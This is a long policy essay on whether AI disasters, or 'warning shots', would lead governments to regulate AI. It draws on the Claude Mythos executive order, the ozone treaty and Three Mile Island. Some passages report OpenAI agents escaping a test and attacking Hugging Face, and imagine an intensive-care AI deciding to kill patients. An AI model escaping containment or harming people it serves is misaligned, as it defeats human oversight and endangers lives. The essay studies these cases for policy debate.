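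The main binding law in this history is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Its rules originally depended on what a system was for, so they fitted a general-purpose chatbot badly. In 2023 the European Parliament added obligations for the makers of the underlying models, and the final law of 2024 requires the developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The discussion of general-purpose AI had begun before ChatGPT. The member states agreed a position that covered it on December 6, 2022, six days after the launch, and they could hardly have drafted it in a week. This is close to what Kingdon would expect, since the policy window helped a proposal that was already under way.

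Some of the other measures did not last. In 2023, President Biden ordered AI companies to share the results of safety tests with the government. President Trump rescinded that requirement on his first day back in office in 2025, according to CIO Dive. Both governments kept their safety institutes but dropped the word "safety" from their names that year. Capability announcements evidently can get AI onto the institutional agenda and even into law, but the resulting policies have a poorer record of surviving a change in the political mood.

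### Claude Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a system whose danger was much easier to see. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a model that can detect highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic first gave access only to a small group, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public.

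Mythos fits the "greater future harms" part of Birkland's definition far better than ChatGPT does. A model that can find a hole in a bank's software can also help someone break in, and people can understand that without a theory about future AI. Bracy reports that Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference in Dublin that attacks used to require time, money and expertise, and that the institute's tests showed this was changing. Governments therefore had some evidence of the general trend that did not come from Anthropic.

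White House officials, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, responded by meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that same month. Mythos led the administration to speed up AI policy work it had already begun, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). CIO Dive calls the result a "striking about-face" for an administration that had dismissed Biden's testing requirement as burdensome.

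Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a powerful model before its release. He postponed the signing at the last moment, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and left participation up to the companies. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and another official pushed for a clause clarifying that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

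The order also directed agencies to strengthen their own defences, devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find and repair software flaws. This was a real change in policy within about two months of an announcement that had harmed nobody, and it is the best evidence among the examples here that governments can respond to a demonstration. It is also evidence that they respond to the particular thing demonstrated, since the order was about hacking, and people who fear losing control of AI would want much more.

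A company has little reason to demonstrate that it cannot control its own product, so planned announcements are unlikely to draw much attention to that danger. The Hugging Face intrusion in July came closer to doing so, but it was not a product launch.

Unlike a company surprised by an accident, Anthropic had time to prepare. It chose when to announce Mythos, what to show and who could use the model. It also had a remedy ready, Project Glasswing, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the government's clearinghouse looked similar in concept. Officials who were worried about Mythos wanted wider access to it for federal agencies. The European Commission also needed an agreement with Anthropic before it could use the model. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed this the day before Trump signed the order.

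All this fits Khanal and colleagues' argument that such events leave governments more dependent on the companies. But Anthropic did not control what happened next. Other technology leaders helped narrow the order, and the administration had its own reasons to avoid anything that might slow American companies down. The industry had a great deal of influence over the outcome, but that does not mean Anthropic got what it wanted.

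### The cryptography disclosures

The announcements of December 2026 gave outsiders even less to examine. On December 2, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, issued a statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that day in *Feds*.

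Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods or the exact discovery dates. They had told the government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

This event does not meet Birkland's requirement that officials and the public learn of an event together. The companies and the government had already settled on an explanation and a remedy when everyone else heard the news. Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist future quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's new guidance on the day it came out.

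The explanation was also favourable to the companies. They pointed out that the weaknesses had always existed, that finding them early gives defenders time, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". All of this may well be true, but it frames the problem as one of old mathematics and foreign competitors, and the solution as upgrading everyone's software. The same discovery could also lead someone to ask whether companies should be building systems that can do this at all, but neither statement raised that question.

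Even so, people outside the companies and the government also discussed the story publicly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), by the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian, describes the days between the two statements. NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said very little, and as Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Others began to guess. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a report that one widely used standard had been "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense.

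On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Two days later, the companies confirmed in a statement that the weaknesses were real but did not make clear how serious they were. Choosing the date had given the companies and the government a head start, but they said so little that they left room for rumours.

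The secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the methods before the weak codes were replaced would help attackers. But it makes it very hard for critics to use the event. On December 5, few people outside the companies and the government could even have told a congressional committee which codes were weak.

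## The views that a disaster would not be enough, or is not needed

Some people who fear advanced AI think governments would fail to act effectively even after a disaster, while others think governments could act without one. A person can hold both views, but the evidence for them differs. The first group mostly points to COVID-19, and the second points to dangers that governments dealt with before many people were hurt. Both groups can cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

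### What has to be in place beforehand

The 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident led to two binding treaties within five months. COVID-19 killed far more people, but governments took more than three years to negotiate one pandemic treaty. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how countries will respond. Past cases suggest that an international agreement is more likely if five conditions hold when the disaster happens.

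| Condition | Why it helps | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing institutions** | A trusted body with its own experts can bring countries together and draft a treaty quickly | Met: the World Health Organization (WHO) already had rules on reporting outbreaks |
| **Clear attribution** | Governments don't have to argue about who or what caused the harm | Not met: people still dispute where the virus came from |
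| **Harm across borders** | Each government has its own reason to want an agreement | Met |
| **Political alignment** | Governments gain more from cooperating than from competing | Mostly not met: China and the United States blamed each other, and rich countries competed for vaccines |
| **Available solutions** | Negotiators can adopt something that already exists | Partly met: vaccines came quickly, but countries had no agreed way to share them |

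Earlier outbreaks had given governments some warning. After SARS in 2003, WHO's members strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks but did not write a new treaty. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, experts called for better international coordination, but countries made no binding commitments.

COVID-19 led to more than either of these. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and in 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. But WHO cannot enforce it, the United States has stayed out, and the negotiators postponed the hard decision about how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens. COVAX, a scheme to distribute vaccines fairly, fell short because wealthy countries bought so much of the supply for their own people. Scientists cooperated much better than governments, sharing genetic data as they collected it and developing vaccines at record speed.

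Prevention has had less attention than relief. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the toll of COVID-19 at between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths and lists several measures that would make another pandemic less deadly. Governments have done surprisingly little to carry out these measures, which include stockpiling protective equipment, planning vaccine distribution in advance, testing wastewater for new diseases, and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light.

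The same essay argues that a pandemic somebody started with the help of AI would be even less likely to lead to limits on AI. The pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. The company whose model the attacker used might have records, but it might also have deleted them or prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. Doctors would probably use AI to fight the outbreak, so people might end up wanting more of it. A government dealing with a severe pandemic may also have no attention left for AI policy, while companies keep developing AI.

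The five conditions are a rough guide. They come from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known, and they overlap, since governments that distrust each other also tend to disagree about causes. They describe what a treaty needs. A single government could regulate the AI companies on its own territory with far fewer of them met, although it might worry about falling behind other countries.

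### Soares's argument from the pandemic

In early 2021, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was advising people in the effective altruism movement to work on pandemic policy because Soares thought it would be a practice run for AI. Soares (2022) concluded in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that the practice run had gone very badly.

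The test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. It looked easy to ban because only a few researchers do the most dangerous work, often with public money, and no large industry depends on it. Some people also suspected that a laboratory accident had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous economic forces behind them, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after the pandemic, they would not manage the harder task of coordinating on AI after a smaller shock.

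Soares considered the possibility that AI might go well with only a little help from governments, in which case their failings would matter less. He also considered that the people giving good advice in 2021 may have been too junior, and that officials might listen to them in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second idea, but thought that anyone who relied on it had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041.

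In one of dozens of replies to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that a government can do well at one thing and badly at another, even if the thing it does well is harder. COVID-19 is then only one example, and there might still be something like a 10% chance of a sane response to AI. Others suggested that governments had done well in banning chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled a conclusion from the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". By that standard, AI is about as hard to ban as anything could be. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better counterexample because many governments would have liked to have them, but the two superpowers had both a reason to stop other countries from getting them and the power to do it.

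A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* also appeared, listed more successes. Governments had repaired their computers before the year 2000, secured Soviet weapons after the Cold War through the Nunn–Lugar programme, and set up a system to track asteroids. A defender of Soares replied that controlling AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. But if the task is that hard, governments would probably fail with or without a disaster, so this reply is no longer about warning shots.

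Fabian Schimpf raised what may be the best objection. Officials mostly thought the virus had come from animals, so they did not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. If so, COVID-19 is evidence of how governments respond when the cause is disputed, and weaker evidence of how they would respond to a disaster that AI had plainly caused. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine development, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. That is a good answer, but it narrows Soares's argument to a point about poor preparation, which is still worrying.

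Later events partly support Schimpf. In May 2025 President Trump, whose administration blames a laboratory in Wuhan for the pandemic, ordered restrictions on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), acknowledges that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such work but finds almost no coordination between countries. So an administration convinced of the cause did act on its own, but it did so five years after the pandemic began, a delay that could be far too long for AI.

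Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, said they had never expected a warning shot to work mainly through governments. They hoped it would persuade AI companies to do more to make their systems safe. Soares said little about that route, but some readers made quick guesses about its chances of success. Thomas Larsen guessed that a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening, an 80% chance of shifting resources towards safety if it did, and a 70% chance of that being enough, for a combined chance of under 6%. Another reader put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%, but thought that even a well-executed plan for using it had only a 5% chance of making the difference, and reached an overall estimate of 0.66%. Their estimates of how likely a warning shot was may differ largely because they counted different events, since the second reader included those that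 scared people about AI without showing the real danger accurately.

### How a disaster could teach the wrong lesson

A disaster that people survive will probably come from a fairly weak AI system. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. AI companies could therefore say that the accident was irrelevant to more powerful systems, or even that it showed the need for them. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the companies could argue that good people needed better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

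The supplement contrasts this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable causes of the fire and build a safer spacecraft. Developers cannot inspect an AI model in this way when it misbehaves. They retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, often without knowing what caused it. Policymakers don't need a full technical explanation to halt a technology, but without one, people can much more easily disagree about what went wrong.

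In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines how this confusion might begin. In her scenario, an AI that controls intensive-care equipment decides that thousands of patients would be better off dead. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One might report a power cut and another a bad software update, and a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people might even debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

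Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning shot for Elmore, who had long followed the debate about whether machines could learn language and left another field to campaign full-time within months of using it. Most people who tried ChatGPT that winter did not start campaigning. Elmore concludes that campaigners should spend their time explaining the danger now, which they would have to do anyway if no disaster ever came. This is close to Birkland's view that an event matters only if groups mobilize around it. But if people must already believe most of the argument, a disaster will mainly mobilize those who are half convinced, and may not convert sceptics as some campaigners hope.

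### Krueger's case that no disaster is needed

David Krueger, who wrote *Warning Shots: A Theory* (August 2026), is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI (Morning Answer Chicago, *David Krueger on AI*). Krueger thinks people who say that governments wait for disasters are comparing AI with the wrong things. Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because it was unlikely to kill them, and some acted afterwards only because the public was angry. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and there may be no smaller accident first. Krueger expects that politicians who understood this would treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power.

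Krueger prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive these would be before anyone had set one off, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. The example is weaker than it looks, because before the first explosion governments were trying to build the bomb. They began to talk about giving it up only after it had destroyed two cities, and then they failed to agree on the details. Jacob Cannell had made a similar point in a 2022 reply to Soares, saying that scientists did persuade Western governments to take the danger seriously, and that the governments responded by speeding up the technology.

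Fear for their own safety could push leaders towards AI for the same reason. In the comments on Krueger's *On the Political Feasibility of Stopping AI*, one reader suggests that American leaders see a choice between gambling on AI, which might keep them in power, and losing to China or to populists at home. Another reader, just back from meetings at congressional offices, was more hopeful, and thought that most politicians don't want to risk building a superintelligence but are afraid to speak out until they know that voters will support them. On this view, modest public pressure would be enough.

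They would also have to believe that the danger is real. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, cites an AI policy adviser rather than a poll. The adviser said in June 2025 that most of Congress did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. That was before Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion, so opinion may have changed since.

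Krueger also has reasons for optimism that don't depend on politicians' fear. One is that job losses could turn the public against AI. Another is that people get very upset about things that matter less. Krueger thinks most of them would care about AI if they were paying attention, and that smaller events and open letters can get their attention. The Hugging Face intrusion is one such event. The letters include the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

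*On the Political Feasibility of Stopping AI* adds that the change could be abrupt. Krueger expects only a very narrow range of concern between a public too calm to demand anything substantial and one that considers getting rid of advanced AI chips moderate, because people who are frightened of AI will distrust complicated rules that only experts can check, while "stop" is easy to understand. This may well describe how a frightened public would behave, but it doesn't explain what would frighten people in the first place.

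Krueger assumes that politicians will recognize their interests and act on them. The reader who thought beliefs change only through visceral experience doubted this, and accepted only Krueger's point that people aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation. But that reader thought fiction could be visceral enough, so neither believes that someone has to die before beliefs change. They disagree about whether argument alone is enough.

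### Policy made before the problem arrives

Governments sometimes act on harms that have not happened yet. Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015) describes how the US government handled nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. In each case officials had mostly forecasts and few victims to point to, and they had to argue about how likely the harm was as well as what to do about it. They sometimes got legislators' attention anyway, as with avian influenza.

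The subtitle of DeLeo's book describes preventive action as "so difficult". One reason is a lack of money. Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, reports DeLeo's complaint that the public asks officials to prevent threats but legislators don't give them the funds to prepare. Another reason is limited attention. The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Why Isn't Government Policy More Preventive?* finds that policymakers can attend to only a tiny share of the things they are responsible for. The British and Scottish governments both adopted the slogan that prevention is better than cure, and both found prevention much easier to announce than to carry out.

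Preventive policy does not always need widespread public attention. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, sort AI policies by the kind of politics they create. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to machines would move money between classes and start a national debate. Safety standards for AI developers would mostly interest regulators, experts and the companies themselves. If that is right, a few committed officials could get such standards adopted without most voters paying attention. The drawback is that the companies would be among the few groups following the issue.

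### The ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays, before anyone had observed the damage the theory predicted. Other uses kept growing, and industry resisted wider controls.

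Countries then agreed to hold talks on CFCs before they knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries met in Vienna and adopted a convention that required them to share information about CFCs but did not limit the chemicals. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution that called for new negotiations and set 1987 as the target for a binding agreement. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) notes that European industry opposed the resolution and that many governments were unenthusiastic. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported in *Nature* a huge hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

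Formal talks began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) draws on declassified records that show President Reagan was personally involved, giving handwritten guidance, and the Council of Economic Advisers helped win over a divided cabinet. Reagan was generally hostile to regulation. He had skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, which would fit Krueger's theory about leaders who feel personally at risk, but nobody has shown that it affected the decision.

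People disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* takes the common view that its discovery led countries to accept limits they had refused in Vienna. But Richard Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly. It did not fit their models, which predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and it might have had natural causes. No one had found an increase in ultraviolet light at ground level either. The proof that CFCs caused the hole came in March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty, and Benedick recalls that governments then moved quickly to strengthen it.

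Public pressure does not seem to explain the treaty either. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone loss ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of respondents said they were seriously concerned about it. The low ranking is a little surprising because the ozone hole was easy to explain. In the New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap says that computer maps made it easy to show. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon points to the public's understanding of the link to skin cancer. But people can understand a danger and still worry more about other problems, such as their drinking water. The poll also took place after the treaty was signed, when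 some respondents may have thought that governments had dealt with the problem.

The ozone hole probably made officials more willing to accept limits, even if the negotiators could not cite it as proof. But it was not why they were negotiating, since they had set the 1987 target before they knew about it. Krueger's side can fairly say that governments restricted a profitable product without a single identified victim. They can add that two of the five conditions were in doubt, because the cause of the hole was unproven and the harm to people was still a forecast.

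Soares's side can point to the other conditions that were already in place for an agreement on ozone. Scientists had been working on ozone depletion for over a decade, and the UN's environment programme had a mandate to run the talks. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had less to lose than it had once claimed, because it had spent years researching alternatives as its patents ran out and, according to the New Republic, had substitutes close at hand. Consumers barely noticed the change. Nobody can offer AI companies a safe substitute for the most powerful systems they hope to build, although weaker models arguably already do most of what customers want.

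The treaty's design may be the most useful part of the precedent for AI. Governments agreed to make moderate cuts while the science was uncertain, and arranged to review them as evidence came in. By the next review, UNEP could report four major findings since the signing that made the danger look worse. Because a treaty already existed, negotiators could act on these findings without starting again.

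### Where they disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about what past disasters changed. Chernobyl and COVID-19 are famous cases, but a fair test would also include disasters that led to no new policy and policies that governments adopted without a disaster. It would also have to separate laws that make the next disaster less likely from laws that pay for the damage. If disasters often led to preventive laws, Soares's pessimism would rely too much on one pandemic.

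People also disagree about whether AI has already had its focusing event. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many observers called it a warning shot when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI did too, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026). The journalist Eoin Higgins disagrees. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), he argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators too readily accepted an industry story about how powerful the agents were. What governments did next is evidence about Krueger's theory only if the intrusion was a focusing event rather than an ordinary security failure; otherwise, the theory is still untested.

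The effect of the next event may also depend on who is ready to use it. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that almost nobody is working on what to do after an ambiguous warning shot. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used them to justify an invasion, although Iraq had not carried them out. *Will there be warning shots?* offers this as a hopeful precedent, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But politicians who wanted to build superintelligence before China does could also use the disaster to justify their plans.

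## What nuclear accidents did to attention and policy

Three Mile Island, the standard American example of a nuclear accident, made many people more afraid of reactors. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and few of the witnesses who spoke to Congress about nuclear power in those years discussed any particular accident. People who talk about an AI Chernobyl usually assume that nuclear accidents had larger effects, turning the public against nuclear power and forcing governments to act.

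### Five days in Pennsylvania

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps failed at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor shut itself down and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor's core. The operators believed the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling while water was escaping. The core overheated and partly melted.

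Nearly all the dangerous radioactive material at Three Mile Island stayed inside the containment building. The two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, reviews two decades of health studies. Most found no clear rise in cancer, but researchers at the University of North Carolina reanalysed an earlier team's data and concluded that radiation had increased leukaemia and lung cancer.

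Nobody could be sure at the time that the release would stay small. On the third day, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Many others left too, over 100,000 people according to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW. That weekend, the NRC feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Four of its five commissioners had agreed to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles when the chairman, who was at the plant, told them that the bubble contained no free oxygen and could not burn. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky later said that the sight of "men in white coats standing around and scratching their heads" shook the public most. The experts did not yet know that the core had melted. Walker thinks they would have called for a full evacuation if they had known.

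Twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened in more than 600 American cinemas. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable, which gave people an idea of how the real accident might end. *The Day After* followed real events instead, and may have worked because its audience remembered bombed cities.

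### What witnesses told Congress

Birkland coded the testimony of 1,390 witnesses at congressional hearings on nuclear power from 1977 to 1990. Of these, 1,154 (83%) did not address any particular accident, a far higher share than at hearings on oil spills. Defenders of the industry were slightly more likely than its critics to mention an accident. If accidents mainly helped the people who wanted change, one would expect the critics to mention them more often.

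Part of Birkland's explanation is that the harm was invisible and disputed. A fisherman can show a committee an empty net, but someone who lived downwind of Three Mile Island could only say they feared getting cancer in twenty years' time. Legislators also had no simple way to tell which estimate of the harm was right. A team from three federal agencies estimated that the accident would cause about one extra cancer death, while Chauncey Kepford, a chemist representing an anti-nuclear group, told a House subcommittee that it might kill hundreds or thousands of people.

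Pictures of the accident were also undramatic. The cooling towers became famous, but they looked the same as before. The damage was inside a sealed building that nobody entered until July 1980.

Birkland's other reason is that two entrenched coalitions were already fighting over nuclear power. Walker's history shows how entrenched they were. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in 1972, and Nader's first national anti-nuclear conference drew 750 people in 1974. In 1975 the group collected about 2,300 signatures calling for a drastic cut in reactor construction, and a society of nuclear professionals responded with more than 32,000 signatures supporting coal and nuclear power. Police arrested over 1,400 demonstrators at a building site in Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. People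 on both sides called it a religious war. Both sides already had established arguments about waste, terrorism, cost and solar power, and they did not need an accident to be heard.

Both sides could also claim that Three Mile Island had proved them right. Critics had said that a meltdown was possible, and one had happened. Defenders had said that a large release of radiation was very unlikely even in a meltdown, and the containment building had held. This is probably why some defenders were willing to talk about the accident.

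An earlier accident, before those coalitions formed, had limited political effects. In October 1966 (Birkland gives the year as 1967), a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor, an experimental plant near Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous release reached the public, and opposition to nuclear power was still local and scattered. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated the industry. John G. Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit* did not appear until 1975, by which time there was an antinuclear movement that could use it.

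Specialists could overlook a warning too. In 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and an operator stopped the leak in time. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, effectively warned other plants. The official investigation of Three Mile Island concluded that a warning could have prevented the accident. The Ohio incident met part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed a greater possible harm, but hardly anyone outside the industry heard about it.

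The 83% figure probably understates how much Three Mile Island affected the agenda. A witness who discussed evacuation plans in 1980 might never mention the accident, even if the committee would not have held the hearing without it. Birkland's figures also leave out protests. Critics held ten rallies across the country on the second weekend after the accident, and on May 6 between 65,000 and 75,000 people demonstrated in Washington, the largest American protest against nuclear power up to that time. The accident mobilized people but did much less to change the arguments they made to Congress.

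### What the regulator and the industry changed

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided appointing anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission reported at the end of October 1979 that equipment had failed, but that the "basic problems are people-related". It found that operators were poorly trained, the control room was confusing, managers had not passed on what they knew about safety, and the NRC was too willing to accommodate the industry. The commission made 44 recommendations, but a proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority.

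The White House endorsed 38 of the recommendations. The NRC suspended new licences while it worked out its response, put direct telephone lines into every plant and began stationing at least two full-time inspectors at each. It also set up planning zones around reactors, out to about ten miles for direct exposure to radiation and fifty miles for contaminated food. From August 1980, a new plant needed a satisfactory emergency plan to get an operating licence. Carter rejected the advice to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator, but appointed a new chairman.

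The Kemeny commission asked the nuclear industry to develop its own "standards of excellence", according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Utilities had already decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they had realized that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin all of them and they wanted to keep the NRC out of their management as far as possible. INPO started work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200.

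INPO inspected plants, rated them and used peer pressure to embarrass the worst performers. In 1987, investigators discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressured the owner's board into replacing the company's top executives.

American reactors typically produced 50% to 60% of their maximum possible output in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later. Several safety indicators, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, improved after the mid-1980s. Some of this improvement would probably have come with experience anyway, but Walker gives the reforms much of the credit.

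Three Mile Island therefore had a large effect on policy, although it did not produce one famous law as the Exxon Valdez spill did. The effect was mainly inside the NRC and the utilities, where a count of congressional testimony would miss it. They did more than increase spending on existing programmes. They had thought of safety mostly as a matter of good equipment, and now they had to think about operators and managers. But they treated the accident as a reason to run reactors better, while nuclear power's most determined critics wanted to close them.

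### How far opinion moved

Before the Three Mile Island accident, most Americans supported nuclear power despite years of controversy. In a *New York Times*–CBS poll in July 1977, 69% approved of building more nuclear plants and 21% disapproved. A week after the accident, 46% approved and 41% disapproved. Walker reports these figures and a smaller change found by the pollster Louis Harris. CBS repeated its question after Chernobyl and after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Gallup asked more broadly whether people favoured nuclear energy, a few days before Fukushima and again a year later.

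| Accident | Poll | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island** | *Times*–CBS, more plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) |
| **Three Mile Island** | *Times*–CBS, a plant in your community | 55% (July 1977) | 38% (April 1979) |
| **Three Mile Island** | Harris, more plants | 57% (October 1978) | 52% (April 1979) |
| **Chernobyl** | CBS, more plants | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986) |
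| **Fukushima** | CBS, more plants | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) |
| **Fukushima** | Gallup, nuclear energy in general | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) |

The large drops are between polls taken far apart. The *Times* and CBS had last asked their question 21 months before Three Mile Island, so the fall of 23 points includes the effect of anything else that changed people's minds in that time, perhaps *The China Syndrome*. Harris had asked only six months earlier and found a fall of five points. The two pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so their results are not directly comparable, but the commonly cited fall from 69% to 46% probably overstates the accident's effect on opinion. The problem is worse for Chernobyl, where the earlier CBS poll in the table is seven years old.

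Many people who opposed new plants were willing to keep the old ones. Just after Three Mile Island, 65% of respondents told Gallup they did not want all operating reactors closed. In May 1986, an ABC News–*Washington Post* poll found that 78% opposed building more plants, but respondents also opposed shutting down existing ones, by 54% to 41%.

The shift in public opinion after Three Mile Island seems to have lasted. Walker concludes that a significant share of Americans moved from ambivalence to opposition, and support for nuclear power was still low when Chernobyl reduced it further. By 2008, support had mostly recovered. The CBS poll in the second week after Fukushima suggests another sharp fall, but Gallup's figures were the same a year after the accident as before it. Either Americans had barely changed their minds about nuclear energy in general, or they had changed them back.

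People who lived near Three Mile Island became angrier as national attention moved on. In April 1979, 69% of them approved of how the government had handled the emergency. By the following March, only 32% did. In between, they had read transcripts of the NRC's confused meetings and two harsh official reports, and had learned that the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor. When NRC staff came to Middletown to explain a plan to release some radioactive gas, about 500 people packed a fire hall and some shouted "liar" and "murderer". The governor then consulted the Union of Concerned Scientists, and even its experts concluded that the release would pose no serious radiation hazard. The undamaged reactor stayed closed until October 1985, partly because of this opposition and partly because the operator's staff had cheated on licensing exams.

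### Why a small release frightened so many people

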